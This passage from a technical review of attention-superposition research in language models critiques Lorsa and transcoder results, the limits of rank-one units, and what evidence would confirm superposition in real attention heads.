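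He and colleagues then estimated how many original heads each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M draws on, by counting the fewest heads that supply more than 90 percent of it. Their main text says that about 25 percent of the units are spread over several heads. The appendix it cites gives a larger share:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1/2 |
| 2 | About 1/4 |
| 3 | About 1/8 |
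| More than 3 | About 1/8 |

By these figures, about half of the units span more than one head, and the 25 percent figure matches only those that need three or more. The count also depends on the cutoff, under which a unit that gets 88 percent of its output from one head counts as spanning two.

A function can span two heads without being in superposition. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a Lorsa head that performs induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on two heads in the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both are induction heads themselves, so this looks more like two heads doing the same work than one function split between them.

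In another experiment, which they used for a different purpose, they fixed Lorsa's QK circuits to those of the original heads, so that each unit had to attend exactly as some original head does. The share of the layer's output left unexplained rose only from 11.3 to 12.4 percent. They conclude, correctly, that Lorsa normally learns something the original QK circuits lack, but the difference is small. It is hard to compare with the 2-to-4-fold increase in units that Jermyn and colleagues found, because this experiment measured error with a fixed number of active units, while theirs measured the number of units at a fixed error.

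### What rank-one units lose

Sparse autoencoders, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all give each unit a single output direction. This makes a unit easy to describe, since one number gives its activity at each position. It also splits jobs that need many directions across several units.

Suppose a head attends to a day of the week and writes the next day, and the model represents the seven days in seven directions at right angles. The OV matrix is then

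W_OV = Σ_k d_{k+1} d_kᵀ

where d_k is the direction for day k and the day after Sunday is Monday. This matrix has rank 7. Rank-one units would split it into "Monday to Tuesday", "Tuesday to Wednesday" and so on, all with the same attention pattern. Nothing in the list of seven units says that they follow one rule. Luger and colleagues make this objection about succession and copying, which they think might be better understood as single behaviours.

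The splitting also affects the argument for superposition because it inflates the number of units. A layer with 12 heads of dimension 64 has room for 768 rank-one units with no overlap between heads, so finding more units than heads supports superposition only if the units are the right size.

Rank-one units can be too small in another way. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 36 and 62, three Lorsa heads carry the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the number is still spread over three units after the decomposition.

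Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural size by grouping features with similar head loadings. The group sizes varied smoothly, with no gap between small and large, so there may be no single right rank for an OV circuit. The researchers had expected many small groups for simple skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction.

Attention patterns seem to need high rank too. Lorsa's performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues gave its queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads had. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble rebuilding attention patterns from rank-one pairs of query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more didn't reduce the error. They suspect that rank-one pieces can't reproduce the patterns, though they haven't ruled out a problem with training.

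Luger and colleagues say that most attention units might fit in ranks 2 to 6, which researchers have some experience interpreting, or that some might need nearly the full dimension of a head. The answer-selection head may be one of these harder, high-rank units. If so, finding better units would not be enough to make attention easy to understand.

### What would confirm attention superposition

In 2025 Jermyn and colleagues reported finding "significant evidence of attention superposition". In May 2026 Luger and colleagues, a group that includes Jermyn, wrote that they suspect attention superposition exists but "have no confirmed example in a real LLM". They also say it isn't clear that the toy models, including Anthropic's own, capture anything that happens in real heads.

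The two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of evidence. The transcoder and Lorsa results are statistics about thousands of learned units, and either duplicated heads or units of the wrong rank could produce some of the same numbers. The same caveat applies to the finding by Bushnaq and colleagues that some weight subcomponents are spread across heads, which they call weak evidence. To confirm an example, someone would have to trace one specific job through the heads that share it.

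Luger and colleagues describe two findings that would count as evidence that a single head is the wrong unit. The first is a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear in a few heads viewed together. The heads that together break lines don't qualify, because each is interpretable alone. The second is a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it is strongly active.

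The synthetic experiments come close to the first. In *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, heads that look uninterpretable alone add up to a computation that the researchers had predicted, so they knew what sum to look for. In a language model, someone would first have to guess the computation, then show that the heads' combined output performs it and that no simpler account of the separate heads would explain the result. They would also need to rule out duplication, for example by checking whether any one head can perform the computation when the others' contributions to it are removed.

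Even that would show only that the heads share a job. To show superposition in the strict sense, a researcher would also have to find the other jobs those heads share and show that the jobs outnumber the heads, without counting one high-rank job as several.
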